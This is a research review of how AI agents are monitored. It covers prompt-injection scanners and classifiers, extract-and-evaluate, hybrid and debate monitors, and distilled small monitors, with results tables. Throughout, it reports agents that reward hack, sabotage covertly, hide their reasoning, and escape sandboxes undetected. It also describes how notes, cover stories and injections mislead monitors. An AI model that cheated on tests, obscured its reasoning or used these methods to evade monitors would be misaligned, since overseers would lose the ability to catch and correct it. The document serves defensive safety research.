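Hiding tool results from the classifier doesn't protect the agent, which has to read them to do its work. An injection that takes over the agent may lead it to propose an action that the classifier then approves. Anthropic therefore runs a scanner on files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the scanner leaves the text in place but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

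To succeed, an attack must get past the scanner and then make the agent propose an action that looks safe and authorised to a classifier that never saw the injected text. Anthropic considers this much harder than getting past either layer alone. The scanner and the classifier can each stop an attack that the other misses, unlike the two stages of a cascade, so adding the scanner should reduce misses. The error rates Anthropic published at launch are for the classifier only, so they don't show how well the scanner works.

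Injected text that one agent reads can also affect another agent. A subagent may start on a harmless task and read an injection halfway through, so the classifier reviews its work at the end. According to Anthropic, the classifier now also reviews each message that Claude sends to another agent before delivery.

### Extracting the evidence before judging it

Removing the agent's words from the transcript can also remove evidence against it, because its reasoning may reveal a harmful aim that its actions don't. For this reason, Anthropic describes its classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary.

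Extract-and-evaluate monitoring is meant to keep the evidence while filtering out attempts at persuasion. One model, the extractor, reads the agent's reasoning and actions and selects the passages relevant to whether the agent did something wrong. Another model, the evaluator, reads only those passages and a description of the agent's task, then gives a suspicion score.

Researchers compared extract-and-evaluate with simpler monitors on three sets of tasks in which some agents had a hidden harmful assignment. SHADE-Arena has long personal-assistance tasks, MLE-Sabotage has machine-learning engineering tasks, and BigCodeBench-Sabotage has single programming problems. Extract-and-evaluate did best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and task set.

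The largest gain was on BigCodeBench-Sabotage, with GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and evaluator. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best simpler monitor, and 19.9 points more when the hidden task was subtle. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the overall gain rose to 31.5 points. The stronger evaluator added little to the cost because it reads only short excerpts. However, this comparison is uneven because the simpler monitors did not use a stronger model.

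The simpler monitors seem to have failed because agents often described the hidden task openly in their reasoning, sometimes word for word. The monitors inferred from this that the user must have wanted the hidden task done, even though they had the user's full instructions. An evaluator that saw only a few excerpts was usually better at detecting that they didn't match the assigned task.

The exception was SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, where having the monitor read all the reasoning and actions worked better. In SHADE-Arena, the extractor fairly often judged the hidden task harmless or justified it, and left out the most suspicious passages. The evaluator couldn't correct this because it never received those passages. The method therefore has the same weakness as a cascade, since the first model still reads the raw text and can be influenced by it. The researchers weren't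 ready to recommend the method for practical use.

Monitors that read only the agent's actions did worst in five of the eight combinations and best in none. Anthropic found that its classifier does better without the agent's messages, but the two tests involve different kinds of misconduct, which may explain the difference. A saboteur's reasoning may reveal a secret aim, but an overeager agent has none, so its reasoning may add little except justifications.

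Monitoring an agent's reasoning also works less well when the agent knows its reasoning is being read. In SHADE-Arena, monitors that read the reasoning did much better when agents believed it was private, while monitors that read only actions did about equally well either way.

Filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three task sets, which suggests it is most useful for the weaker models that developers are likely to choose as triagers. However, both models are old, and the transcripts were at most about 40,000 tokens long, so the gains may not hold for today's models or for runs that last for hours.

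### Tests against prompt injection

Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's Auto-review on synthetic cases of prompt injection. It denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside service. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The added cases that it allowed were mostly ones it rated as not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed with that rating.

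Human and automated testers at OpenAI also found cases in which the reviewer was misled into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. OpenAI was working to fix these, but it doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

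| | Attacks that succeeded with review | Attacks that succeeded without review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The result for Claude is weak evidence about what the classifier adds. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The zero is also less certain than 720 attempts per model would suggest, because ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the 95% upper limit is about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten tries.

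The Codex result is more informative because many attacks succeeded when there was no reviewer. The success rate was about 70% lower in Auto-review mode, but the sandbox may account for part of the difference, since the comparison mode had neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. The remaining 5.83% success rate is consistent with OpenAI's 99.3% because OpenAI measured how often the reviewer denied dangerous actions, while Trajectory Labs measured how often an attack got through the whole system, including through actions the reviewer may never have seen.

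The comparison between the two products is less reliable. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. The test also didn't cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attack designed for the system under test may succeed much more often. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security researcher got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't show how well a system will resist an attacker who studies it.

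### The same accusation in harmless and harmful programs

Ferrao and Kumar ran a small exploratory test of how text affects a monitor's judgement. They used pairs of short programs that solve the same problem, one harmless and one with a backdoor that gives a wrong answer to one input. They added the same note to both programs in a pair, so the note alone couldn't reveal which one had the backdoor. Some notes were unrelated to the program, while others were accusations that it had a backdoor, either in general terms or with the input and wrong answer named.

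The test included their own two monitors, Gleipnir 4B and Gleipnir 27B, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The scores below measure how well each monitor ranked the backdoored programs above the harmless ones at false-positive rates of up to 20%. A perfect monitor would score 1, and guessing 0.1.

| Monitor | No note | Unrelated note | General accusation | Specific accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
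| Gleipnir 4B | 0.690 | 0.360 | 0.171 | 0.143 |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.818 | 0.578 | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.904 | 0.679 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.965 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Either accusation reduced the 4B monitor's performance to close to chance. With the specific accusation, it gave both kinds of program very high suspicion scores, averaging 0.85 for the harmless ones and 0.87 for the backdoored ones. A probe on the monitor's activations could still tell them apart, so the activations contained relevant information that the monitor's answers didn't reflect.

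The 27B monitor did better with an accusation than without one, and with the specific accusation it ranked all 81 pairs correctly. The accusation may have made it examine the code more closely, or the details may have shown it where to look. But an unrelated note lowered its score.

Size may not explain the difference between the two monitors, because they also had different instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 started with the highest score and did worse under an accusation, although it failed to score some of the programs.

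A triager that uses a fixed threshold can fail even if it ranks programs correctly. Ferrao and Kumar set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless programs without notes. When the harmless programs carried an accusation, all five monitors in the table flagged at least 93% of them. In a cascade, this would send many false alarms to the next stage. If people audited only the highest-scoring cases, real problems could be hard to find among the false alarms.

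Some text lowered suspicion instead. In 28 of the pairs, the researchers could add a cover story that presented the backdoor as an intended requirement. On these pairs, the 4B monitor's score fell from 0.604 to 0.062, which is below chance, and the 27B monitor's score fell from 0.825 to 0.600. The 27B monitor's drop is uncertain because the sample is small.

Openly asking the monitor for a harmless rating made it more likely to flag the program. At a strict threshold, both Gleipnir monitors flagged every harmless program that contained such a request. In a simulated workplace, the researchers showed innocent agents a message that was addressed to the monitor and accused another worker of wrongdoing. The 4B monitor flagged 82% of the agents that received it, and the 27B monitor flagged none.

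These results come from programs written by one model and notes written by another, with the note always in the same place. The researchers didn't test accurate notes, though most of the notes a monitor would see in ordinary code are accurate.

Ferrao and Kumar also tested what happens when the agent's comments are removed. In one set of runs, a coding agent had cheated on programming tasks and usually left a comment disclosing it. Without the comments, the 4B monitor flagged 50% of the cheats instead of 75%, while the 27B monitor flagged 89% instead of 84%. In a second set of runs, the 4B monitor flagged 35 of 37 cheats both with and without the comments. Removing an agent's comments can therefore lower a small monitor's recall when the agent discloses its cheating, but it doesn't always.

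## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger agents

To catch misconduct, a monitor has to notice something odd in the transcript and then judge whether it is harmful. A weaker model can fail at either step. Anthropic's classifier usually noticed the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Among the inexpensive monitors that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested, about half of the failures were in noticing and the rest were in judging. A monitor that overlooks things may need a better view of the transcript, while one that misjudges them may need clearer rules or more ability.

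### GPT-4o and a stronger coding agent

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) was an early demonstration of weak-to-strong monitoring. GPT-4o monitored an unnamed reasoning model that OpenAI was still training. This model came from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and did better than both on hard reasoning tasks. GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer and didn't write out a chain of thought before answering.

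The agent had to change a code repository so that all its unit tests passed. It learned to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Two cheats spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it made the program skip tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple text search and check the monitors against the results.

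One GPT-4o monitor read the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and a second also read its chain of thought. A third monitor, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, read the full transcript.

| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both cheats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
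| GPT-4o-mini, actions and chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Reading the chain of thought cut GPT-4o's misses from 40% to 5%. The precision figures are less exact because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, while the text search counted only two kinds. Precision was also high partly because cheating was so common during this training run.

The monitor flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's researchers noticed them, and it also caught less common cheats that worked only on particular problems.

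However, the conditions made judging easy. The agent often wrote openly that a task looked hard and that it could get around the tests. The monitor's instructions listed the kinds of cheating to look for and stated that cheating was never acceptable, however complex the task. GPT-4o therefore didn't have to work out the agent's purpose from the code or decide whether a user might have allowed the cheating. The 95% figure is good evidence that a weak model can notice an open admission, but much weaker evidence that it can judge ambiguous conduct.

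Even here, some failures were errors of judgement. Baker and colleagues give two examples of cheats that the monitor missed even though it had identified what the agent did. In one, the agent had also written some working code, and the monitor judged everything correct. In the other, the monitor detected the skipped tests but classified them as covering only optional features.

GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict. Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the long prompt and the instructions, so its 12% may understate what a model of that size can detect. They used the first prompt they tried and hadn't trained either model for monitoring, which other researchers have since done with small models.

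A further experiment tested whether a developer could use such a monitor to train an agent not to cheat. The researchers rewarded a less advanced agent for passing the tests without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought. The agent cheated less but still often, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero because the agent's reasoning no longer revealed its intentions. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting agent is somewhat less capable.

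### Giving the monitor more time to reason

OpenAI followed this up in December 2025 with a wider set of tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends both on what the agent's output reveals and on what the monitor can understand. For example, a monitor that reads only English can't use an agent's French reasoning, even if all the evidence is there.

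Their score is

recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so the researchers could use it to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

Most of the tests used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. It did much better when it saw only the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions and final answers, and it generally did best when it saw everything. Weak monitors judging a strong agent improved when they had more time to reason, and the extra time helped more when they could read the agent's chain of thought. An operator who can't use a larger monitor may get some of the benefit by letting a smaller one think for longer. Claude Code's first stage does the opposite to save computing. These results fit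 OpenAI's finding that stronger reviewers were better at approving Codex's actions.

The operator can also replace the agent with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such an agent was easier to monitor and could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, although the smaller agent used more computing overall.

All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. The misconduct scores also depended on how the answer key labeled failed attempts. Most of the low scores came from false alarms rather than misses, and in two of the test sets the monitors often flagged agents that had tried to carry out a harmful task and failed. The answer key counted those runs as harmless, so these flags were scored as false alarms, and the researchers had to filter some of the runs out.

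*Can weak AI watch strong AI* describes a much smaller experiment that ran into the same difficulty, a personal pilot with 20 programming tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent. Two of the monitors, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 42% and 58% of the runs labelled harmless. Their explanations showed that they were objecting because the agent had rewritten the tests for its own code, which the answer key didn't list as misconduct. With those runs relabelled, both false-positive rates dropped to almost zero. The pilot is too small to rank the monitors, but it shows that an incomplete answer key can inflate a monitor's false-positive rate.

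### Splitting up a long transcript

Agents that work for hours produce transcripts in which a few harmful steps may appear among hundreds of ordinary ones. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to organise a monitor for such runs. They gave agents an ordinary task and a covert harmful one, such as sharing private information. Some tasks came from SHADE-Arena, where agents work by calling tools. The researchers built a second set, CUA-SHADE-Arena, for agents that operate a computer, based on an existing simulated workplace called TheAgentCompany.

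The simplest monitor reads the whole transcript and gives it one suspicion score. A hierarchical monitor splits the transcript into parts, summarises each part and judges the summaries together. A sequential monitor reads one part at a time and carries its assessment forward to the next.

Kale and colleagues combined the last two designs. Their hybrid monitor divides the transcript into consecutive parts and summarises each one. It then reads the summaries in order, updating its assessment as it goes, so that it can connect a harmless-looking early step with a later one. Its final score reflects the whole run without the monitor having to consider it all at once.

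Summarising a short stretch makes it easier to notice an odd step, and reading the summaries in order supplies the context for judging it. As with extract-and-evaluate monitoring, the later assessment can't recover a harmful step that a summary leaves out.

The hybrid consistently outperformed the existing designs and enabled weaker models to monitor stronger agents reliably. The monitor's structure mattered more than extra information about the agent, which helped less than the researchers had expected. Agents that knew about the monitoring were substantially harder to catch. Kale and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence that language models and human overseers still lack robustness against an agent trying to avoid detection.

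### Sending people only the flagged cases

Kale and colleagues also tested having a person discuss a case with the monitor, which then updated its judgement of the agent's conduct. This worked best when people received only cases the monitor had already flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose by about 15%.

That may look impossible, since a second stage can't recover anything the first has dropped. The explanation is that the comparison holds the final false-positive rate fixed. Suppose a monitor working alone needs a strict threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and catches 60% of harmful runs. With people behind it, the operator can lower the threshold until the monitor flags 75% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. If people then keep 92% of the real alerts and clear four fifths of the false ones, the system catches 69% of harmful runs, again with 1% false alarms. That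 is a 15% improvement on 60%, although recall still can't go above 75%. (These numbers are made up, apart from the 1% and the 15%.)

Sending people selected cases also lets them spend their time on judging, which they are good at, because the monitor has already spotted most of what needs attention. By contrast, the human auditors who had to read whole transcripts of research assignments missed much of the sabotage and flagged many honest assignments. The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so comparing them doesn't show how much the selection helped.

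In deployment, far fewer of the flagged cases would be real, and people's attention might fade, as it did among the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Debate and the weakest monitors

Other models can also help a monitor by arguing about the transcript. *No One Monitor Fits All* (ICLR 2026) compared strategies based on debate and on interrogation with direct monitoring. It covered five models, five strategies and two types of task. In blind debate, the judge reads only the debaters' arguments, not the agent's transcript.

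Blind debate had the highest average score across the models, but no strategy was best for all of them. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. GPT-4o's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked the runs, rose by 0.31. GPT-4o-mini improved less, whichever strategy it used. The paper concludes that there is a capability threshold and that stronger models benefit disproportionately from the strategies.

GPT-5's result complicates that conclusion, because the strongest monitor didn't need help. Models of intermediate strength may benefit most. GPT-4o could follow an argument about the transcript and still had room to improve. Its AUROC rose by 0.31, and since a perfect score is 1, it must have started at 0.69 or lower (guessing would score 0.5). GPT-4o-mini also had room to improve but couldn't make much use of the help.

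*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible reason. This 2026 study gave weaker judges code and logic problems on which a stronger model proposed an answer and a critic attacked it, and compared this with consultancy, in which there is no critic. Debate helped in the three most capable of the five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, the judges checked far less when there was a critic, and debate made no difference.

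A weak judge may thus do less of its own work when it is given an argument. The same study found that extra rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. For a cascade, that would mean one extra model call per case instead of a whole debate.

People seem to use debate better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed, while consultancy only made them more confident. The effect of debate on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline. Panels of copies of one model didn't fix this, because wrong positions were at least as persuasive within them as right ones. Neither debate study involved monitoring long agent runs, so they bear only indirectly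 on triage, but they suggest caution about replacing the people in Kale and colleagues' experiment with another weak model.

### Why the two conference papers disagree

Kale and colleagues found that a better-organised monitor lets weak models watch strong agents. *No One Monitor Fits All* found that monitoring strategies do not significantly improve weak monitors. The experiments differ in several ways, so the two findings may not conflict.

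The most important difference is probably the kind of help each method gives the judge. The hybrid monitor breaks a long reading task into shorter ones, which should help a model that loses track of details. Debate gives the judge competing arguments, which may draw its attention to odd steps but leave it with the harder task of deciding which side is right. A model that mainly fails to notice things could gain a lot from the hybrid monitor and little from debate.

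Weaker models also vary widely in ability. GPT-4o-mini often failed to return any verdict in OpenAI's tests, and changing how the debaters are arranged won't fix a monitor that can't follow its instructions. A model that can follow them may still be much less capable than the agent it monitors. So even if weak models can monitor strong agents, there may be a minimum level of ability below which they can't.

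The tasks also differ. Kale and colleagues gave agents secret assignments that conflicted with their visible ones, so a monitor can often recognise harm by comparing the agent's actions with its visible task. *No One Monitor Fits All* included reward hacking, in which the agent pursues its assigned task by illegitimate means, so the monitor has to judge whether a shortcut is acceptable.

Finally, the headline figures measure different things. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. The part of the curve up to a false-positive rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that area, so nearly all of GPT-4o's gain of 0.31 must come from thresholds with higher false-positive rates. Those thresholds would produce too many false alarms for most triagers of rare misconduct. Conversely, a large gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, like the one from human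 review, could leave AUROC almost unchanged. An operator needs to know recall at the false-positive rate the system will run at.

The papers agree that giving a monitor more information doesn't always help. In Kale and colleagues' tests, briefing the monitor about the agent made little difference. *No One Monitor Fits All* found that reading the agent's reasoning sometimes made judges perform worse on reward-hacking tasks. The work on extract-and-evaluate monitoring also found that monitors often did better with less information.

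In OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o, also on reward hacking, the chain of thought instead raised recall from 60% to 95%. The difference may come from what the agents wrote and how firmly the monitors' instructions ruled out excuses. A cheat is easier to notice when the agent's reasoning describes it openly, but harder to judge when the reasoning justifies it, especially for a weak monitor, which is less able to counter the justification. OpenAI's instructions explicitly told the monitor not to accept such excuses.

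Blind debate may work because it keeps the agent's own words away from the judge, much as extract-and-evaluate filters out most of them. But an extractor may drop evidence against the agent, whereas including that evidence helps a debater argue that the agent misbehaved.

### Monitoring agents that operate a computer

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, studied agents that obey harmful requests, such as to disable a firewall or steal passwords. The harm comes from the user's request, so the monitor doesn't need to find out whether the agent has a secret aim. The researchers ran nine models as agents on 52 such tasks and had four models monitor them. They also used 52 common malicious chatbot prompts, such as requests for fake news.

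The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each monitor flagged, averaged over the nine agents.

| Monitor | Computer tasks, actions only | Computer tasks, with the agent's reasoning | Common malicious prompts, with the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 78.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% | 71.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.6% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 81.4% | 94.0% |

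All four monitors did much worse on computer tasks than on the common prompts. The harm in a single command from a sequence is often harder to see than the harm in a request for fake news. In one run, the agent copied image files into another folder. The monitor that read only the commands classified this as harmless, while the monitor with the agent's reasoning flagged it because the reasoning showed that the copying was meant to be stealthy.

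The agent's reasoning could also mislead the monitor. In another run, an agent pushed the computer's processor to its limit and then shut the machine down. A monitor that read only the commands flagged them. When it also read the agent's reasoning, the monitor still noticed every step but wrongly described the actions as a legitimate stress test.

Access to the agent's reasoning may have contributed less to the improvement than the table suggests. Monitors that read the reasoning also saw the user's instruction, which was often incriminating on its own. The actions-only figures exclude runs in which the agent refused immediately, so the two columns cover slightly different tasks.

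Tian and colleagues then had the monitors summarise individual interactions and combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This raised detection by up to 13%, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result is consistent with Kale and colleagues' finding that summaries help, and with the finding in *No One Monitor Fits All* that stronger monitors gain more from a given method. But the comparison involved only two monitors and one agent, and with 52 tasks, each task changes the detection rate by almost two percentage points, so a few tasks could account for the difference.

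The table also doesn't show that newer monitors are better. Claude 4 Sonnet beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged more than either when they had the agent's reasoning. The researchers tested the monitors only on harmful tasks and report no false-positive rate, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 100%. GPT-4o may have been the best judge of harm, or it may just have been the most likely to flag any run.

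### Agents that reveal less

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, has since examined whether newer agents are harder to monitor. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* with a technical report. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

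One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. A monitor can read a chain of thought only if the agent writes one, and a capable enough agent may not need to. AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long stretches. AISI didn't test how often agents do this without explicit instructions.

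AISI also tested whether agents could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts, and another recent model, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent, did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape.

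The 45% depends on how often the agent escapes as well as how often the monitor misses an escape, so it isn't the monitor's false-negative rate. Suppose a monitor misses half of all successful escapes. If agents improve from succeeding in 30% of attempts to succeeding in 90%, undetected escapes rise from 15% to 45% of attempts, even though the monitor is as good as before. A more capable agent can therefore do more undetected harm even if it is no harder to detect.

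Developers report a similar decline. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Ifeng reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's outlook has also changed. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about the trends they had measured. Eleven months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how much they can control what they write in it. They call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that scaling up will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

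A widening gap between agent and monitor would affect noticing and judging differently. When an agent writes down less of its reasoning, every monitor has less to notice. A monitor as capable as the agent can understand more of the actions, but it can't read reasoning that isn't there. Judging gets harder mainly for the weak monitor, which may understand less of what the agent is doing as the gap grows. GPT-4o could stand in for a better programmer because the agent explained itself, but without the explanations it missed 40% of the instances of two very simple cheats.

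The decline isn't uniform, however. In AISI's tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. By contrast, Guan and colleagues found agents misbehaving without any sign of it in their reasoning in tests where tools failed and the agent only had to claim that it had finished the task, which takes no planning.

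## Small monitors trained to copy a large one

Most of the monitors in those experiments were general-purpose models working from a prompt. A developer can also train a small model only to monitor, using a large model's judgements as training data. Ferrao and Kumar did this with their Gleipnir monitors, released in November 2026. The 4B and 27B versions both started as open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The monitors judge the agent's visible actions and don't rely on its private reasoning or activations, because Ferrao and Kumar think either could become unreliable in future models.

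### Learning the teacher's probabilities

The large model, called the teacher, is Kimi K3. It reads a transcript along with a long description of what counts as misconduct, and answers with a single token, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could record p, the probability of 1 as a share of the combined probability of 1 and 0. If 1 was nine times as likely as 0, they recorded p = 0.9. They did this once for each of 8,688 training transcripts, half of them harmless.

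The small monitor answers in the same form. If z₀ and z₁ are the raw scores it gives to the tokens 0 and 1, its suspicion score is

s = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁) = σ(z₁ − z₀),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal raw scores give s = 0.5, and a lead of 2.2 for the token 1 gives s = 0.9.

Training adjusts the monitor to reduce the loss

L = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

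For any p, the loss is smallest when s = p, so it trains the monitor to match the teacher's confidence as well as its verdict. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.33, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.08. A score of 0.999 also gives 0.69, so the loss penalizes extreme overconfidence about as much as an uninformative score of 0.5.

Each transcript also had a label, which Ferrao and Kumar used only to remove 852 transcripts on which the teacher's verdict was wrong. This keeps the monitor from copying those mistakes, but it also means the monitor never trains on the harm that its teacher missed.

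### Why a single pass is cheap

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. When Ferrao and Kumar had the two untrained base models write a rationale before giving a score, scoring each transcript took about ten times as long as reading the score directly from the two tokens. Low-precision arithmetic and faster software shorten the time further, so the 27B monitor scores a typical test transcript of about 10,000 tokens in a fifth of a second. The low-precision arithmetic did not reduce the 27B's accuracy, but the 4B lost some even after extra training to compensate.

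Checking a transcript after every action takes more computation, because the transcript keeps growing and the monitor would have to reread it from the start each time. The 96 transcripts in the speed test needed 1,882 of these checks, about 20 each, and the monitor had to process 12 times as much text as with one check per transcript. Prefix caching avoids most of the rereading by storing the computation for text the monitor has already read. With caching, checking every action took the 27B monitor 3.3 times as long as checking each transcript once, compared with 12.2 times without it. Each check took 41 milliseconds on average, and monitoring 1,000 transcripts this way cost $1.79.

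Frequent checks help with the timing problem that Pramod and colleagues found, but they also give a harmless run about 20 chances to cross the threshold. Gleipnir's published error rates come from one check per transcript, so an operator who checks every action would probably need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at the same level. Caching also changes the scores slightly. For the 27B model, the average change was 0.01, but the largest was 0.18, enough to change the verdict in a borderline case.

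### Results on six benchmarks

Ferrao and Kumar's main measure, which they also used to score the accusation test, is called pAUROC@20. If TPR(u) is a monitor's recall when its false-positive rate is u, then

pAUROC@20 = (1 / 0.2) ∫₀^0.2 TPR(u) du.

This is the monitor's average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. Only a twentieth of that range lies below a false-positive rate of 1%, so recall at that rate is a better guide to how a monitor would perform in use.

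The tests covered 6,395 transcripts from six benchmarks that Ferrao and Kumar had not used in training. The misconduct included following injected instructions, weakening security settings, sabotaging machine-learning research, and pursuing covert tasks in SHADE-Arena.

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 transcripts | pAUROC@20 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | $0.09 | 0.770 | 60.6% |
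| Gleipnir 27B | $0.41 | 0.951 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the 27B's untrained base model | $1.85 | 0.890 | 80.4% |
| Kimi K3, the teacher | $25.12 | 0.908 | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with written reasoning | $94.79 | 0.942 | not reported |

Gleipnir 27B's score is level with Claude Opus 4.6's, given its 95% confidence interval of 0.941 to 0.960, and it costs 229 times less. The price comparison favours Gleipnir because it uses Anthropic's list price for Opus and assumes that Gleipnir's rented GPU is never idle. The untrained base model already scores 0.890 and would cost as much as Gleipnir on the same system, so the saving doesn't come from training.

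The 27B's apparent lead over its teacher comes from one SHADE-Arena task. In that task, an agent books flights for conference visitors, and in the attack runs it buys nearly all the tickets from an airline that charges about twice as much as the alternatives. The user had told the agent to book whatever flights it thought best, so it isn't obvious that these purchases are harmful. Without the task, the 27B scores 0.972 and the teacher 0.969.

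Copying the teacher's probabilities helped the smaller monitor most. In early versions, the 4B averaged 0.716 when trained on plain harmful-or-harmless labels and 0.792 when trained on the probabilities. The 27B scored about the same either way. Ferrao and Kumar suggest that the 27B's base model may already have been close to the teacher.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about agents that work for hours, because the set excludes every transcript longer than 28,000 tokens. That removed 650 of SHADE-Arena's 1,500 transcripts. Among the rest, Kimi K3 scored 0.663 on the shortest quarter and 0.499 on the longest.

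If one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 115 of the 27B model's alerts would be correct, given its recall and false-positive rate in the table.

### Monitors that write out their reasoning

Gleipnir builds on *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* (2026), in which Sinha, Naik and colleagues trained open models to explain their judgements. As Ferrao and Kumar describe the method, a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote four candidate judgements for each transcript. Each judgement included observations, the case that the agent was innocent, the case that it was misaligned, and a conclusion with a score from 0 to 10. Another model rated the candidates, and the monitors learned to write judgements like the best ones. Some monitors then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate and well-ranked scores.

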